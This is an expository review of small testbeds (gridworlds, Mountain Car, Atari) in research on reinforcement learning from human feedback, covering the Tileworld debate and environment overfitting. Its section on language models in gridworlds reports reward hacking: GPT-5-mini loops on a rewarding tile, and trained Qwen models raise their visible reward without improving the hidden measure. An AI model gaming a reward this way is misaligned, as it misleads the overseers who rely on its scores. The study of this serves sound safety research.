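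Interfaces also varied. In Knox and Stone's studies, trainers had one key for +1 and one for −1. They knew that pressing more often made the message stronger, but they didn't know the keys' numeric values. The dog's trainers had a slider, and Sophie's players could point at objects. Knox and Stone warned that changes to the interface, the instructions, the algorithm or the task might produce qualitatively different results.

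Simulated teachers can hide the effects of state-space size because they don't get tired. If a person had trained Advise on the larger Frogger board and stopped after a few hundred labels, the method would have seemed unable to handle more states.

### The dispute over small testbeds

Researchers debated simplified worlds long before anyone used one to study how agents learn from human praise. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in a simulated world that changed unpredictably. Experimenters could adjust both the robot and the world to find out which way of reasoning worked best under which conditions.

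Three years later, Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen published an article on benchmarks and testbeds in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 14, No. 4, 1993). In it, Hanks objected to two experiments in Pollack's Tileworld. Cohen (1995) quotes the objection at length in *Ecological Validity*. Hanks thought the robot's planning method was practical only because the testbed was so simple. The robot had at most four basic actions, had perfect information without using any resources to get it, and pursued only one kind of goal. He thought such results would matter only if someone could show that the lessons still held once the simplifying assumptions were relaxed.

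Most of Hanks's list also describes the 30-state gridworld, where the agent had four actions, an exact map and one goal. When Knox and Stone relaxed one of their assumptions by no longer updating every cell, their most encouraging result became much weaker. This supports Hanks's worry, but it also shows that a small world is useful, because the team could make that one change and measure its effect.

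Cohen defended controlled experiments, arguing that complexity doesn't prevent control. An experimenter can let most factors vary at random and hold only a few fixed, as psychologists do with people. But Cohen agreed with Hanks that control shouldn't make the results irrelevant. Cohen thought the best protection against this was to start from a question that mattered outside the experiment.

The case for small worlds in AI safety was similar. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each task, the agent received a visible reward, but the researchers graded it on a hidden measure of what they really wanted. They argued that simple grids make the learning problem easy and leave fewer possible explanations for a failure. They also described the grids as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely there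 is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated. Passing these checks doesn't show that an algorithm is safe elsewhere.

Researchers' use of the testbeds also drew criticism. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, described "environment overfitting", in which a designer adjusts an algorithm to a familiar task until it does well there and badly elsewhere. A simulator makes this easy because the designer can run it as often as they like. In the extreme case, someone could enter the known best policy for Mountain Car and beat every program that learns. The team included Peter Stone, who had used Mountain Car to test TAMER, and Brian Tanner, who had helped create RL-Glue.

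Whiteson and colleagues proposed keeping small tasks but testing an algorithm on many randomly drawn versions of a task, so that the designer couldn't know in advance which versions the algorithm would face. In one example, a simulated helicopter has to hover in an unknown wind. For human feedback, the equivalent would be to draw new trainers as well as new tasks. Several of the early studies fell short of this because co-authors did the training or a simulated teacher used settings that suited one algorithm.

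The most direct test of whether small tasks lead to the same conclusions as Atari comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent called Rainbow combined the deep Q-learning method DQN with six improvements, and its designers measured what each one contributed across 57 Atari games. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimated that each game took about five days to train, so five runs of all 57 would take 1,425 days on one graphics processor. The paper repeated the analysis on four small tasks, including Mountain Car, and on five miniature Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid.

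The main conclusion held, since combining all six improvements still gave the best agent overall. But distributional learning, which predicts the range of possible returns instead of just their average, did not help as consistently as it had in the full Atari games. In the smaller tasks it sometimes made DQN worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the results. A researcher using only the small tasks would have recommended the right agent but might have misjudged distributional learning.

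On the small tasks, Obando-Ceron and Castro also noticed that DQN did better with a different loss function. They checked this on 60 Atari games, where the new loss function and a newer optimiser clearly beat the original pair. They acknowledged that revisiting a known result is much easier than discovering it, so the study doesn't show that small tasks would have produced Rainbow.

Atari results don't always carry over to human feedback either. Ibarz and colleagues couldn't get distributional learning to work with their learned rewards, even though it had helped agents that learned from the score in the same kind of game. They mention this only briefly among their failed ideas, and it wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that changing the source of the reward can matter as much as changing the size of the state space.

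Small tasks are easy to repeat many times, but less so when people are involved. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that ten runs on the simplest tasks gave inconclusive results, so they ran 100 with little extra computation. Researchers can't repeat an experiment 100 times with the same volunteer. A short task does let them recruit more people, though. The continuing gridworld experiment had 107 trainers, whereas each human result in Atari from 2017 came from a single run.

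### Language models in gridworlds

Gridworlds have come back into use as tests for language models. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) chose them because they are easy to write out as text, simple enough to study in depth, and easy to make harder. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give a more practical reason. Researchers usually discover reward hacking after the fact, in large commercial systems they can't retrain. A small grid lets them produce it on demand and test remedies.

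Four language models from 2025 were tested on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds. They were given the grid and the available actions, but no description of the goal. In Boat Race, where the agent should go round a track, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a rewarding tile and back off it, even after noting that it was going back and forth. This looks much like a positive circuit, although the reward came from a program rather than a human trainer.

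However, the loop was a poor way to earn reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which followed the track, averaged 24.1 points of visible reward against GPT-5-mini's 9.4, so the loop may show weak planning as much as reward hacking. The training experiments are stronger evidence. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but performance on the hidden measure didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

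Language models also weaken the argument that small grids leave few possible explanations for an agent's behavior. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum on the hidden measure because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. In another task, GPT-5-mini misjudged its position and moved into lava. Both results came from misreading the grid, so neither is strong evidence about safety. A table-based learner can't make this kind of mistake because it doesn't interpret the symbols.

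When language model agents can see only part of a grid, even leading models tend to backtrack needlessly. A researcher then can't easily tell whether the model can't reach the goal or isn't really pursuing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to limit this problem by letting the model see the whole grid.

### Which questions the shared domains encouraged

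Cohen observed that research tools encourage certain habits. The shared domains encouraged quantitative questions, such as how many keypresses an agent needs or which algorithm scores highest after fifteen minutes. They were also well suited to studying the teachers, because an experimenter could watch someone stop giving feedback, change their standards or try to point at the next object, and then ask them about it.

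Disagreement between trainers was much harder to see. In most of the early studies each trainer had their own agent, so two people with opposite habits produced two different agents. Several contractors could work on the same Atari run, but the reward model treated an unexpected choice as a random mistake. That is reasonable in Pong, where people agree that the player should hit the ball, but when people judge text, a minority view may be a considered opinion. This problem had come up with Cobot in 2000, but researchers mostly adopted testbeds that anyone could download.

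Raters in these domains could also make each judgement quickly, without long reading, so researchers had little reason to ask what happens when raters run out of time. Researchers also chose tasks in which an ordinary adult could recognise good performance, which left out work that people can't judge.

Leike and colleagues ran into this limit when designing their gridworlds. They considered it important to study reward learning and scalable oversight (how people can supervise work that is too long or difficult to check in full), but left both out because they found them harder to specify as gridworlds. Three members of the team, including Leike, also worked on reward learning in the 2017 Atari paper.

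Publishing habits may have further narrowed the questions researchers studied. Obando-Ceron and Castro report that major conferences seldom accepted papers on new reinforcement learning methods without results on a standard large benchmark, such as Atari or simulated robots. In research on human feedback, using those benchmarks encourages simulated teachers, because few laboratories can pay people to label dozens of long runs.

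Later researchers used the early findings unevenly. Poole and Lee call the field "rather chaotic" and list five reviews from 2018 to 2021 that divide it in different ways. One is organised around the distinction between short-sighted and far-sighted learning, which Knox and Stone had drawn attention to. Knox and Stone had found accounts of positive circuits from 1998 and 1999 in work on programmed rewards. Their contribution was to connect the problem to human praise and to the way episodes end.

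Ibarz and colleagues cite the 2009 paper on TAMER, and when they discuss reward pits they credit MacGlashan and colleagues with the point that people are bad at shaping rewards. They don't cite Knox and Stone's later work on discounting, which would have given them reason to expect trouble when raters rewarded progress towards a door. Farquhar and colleagues cited that work in 2025.
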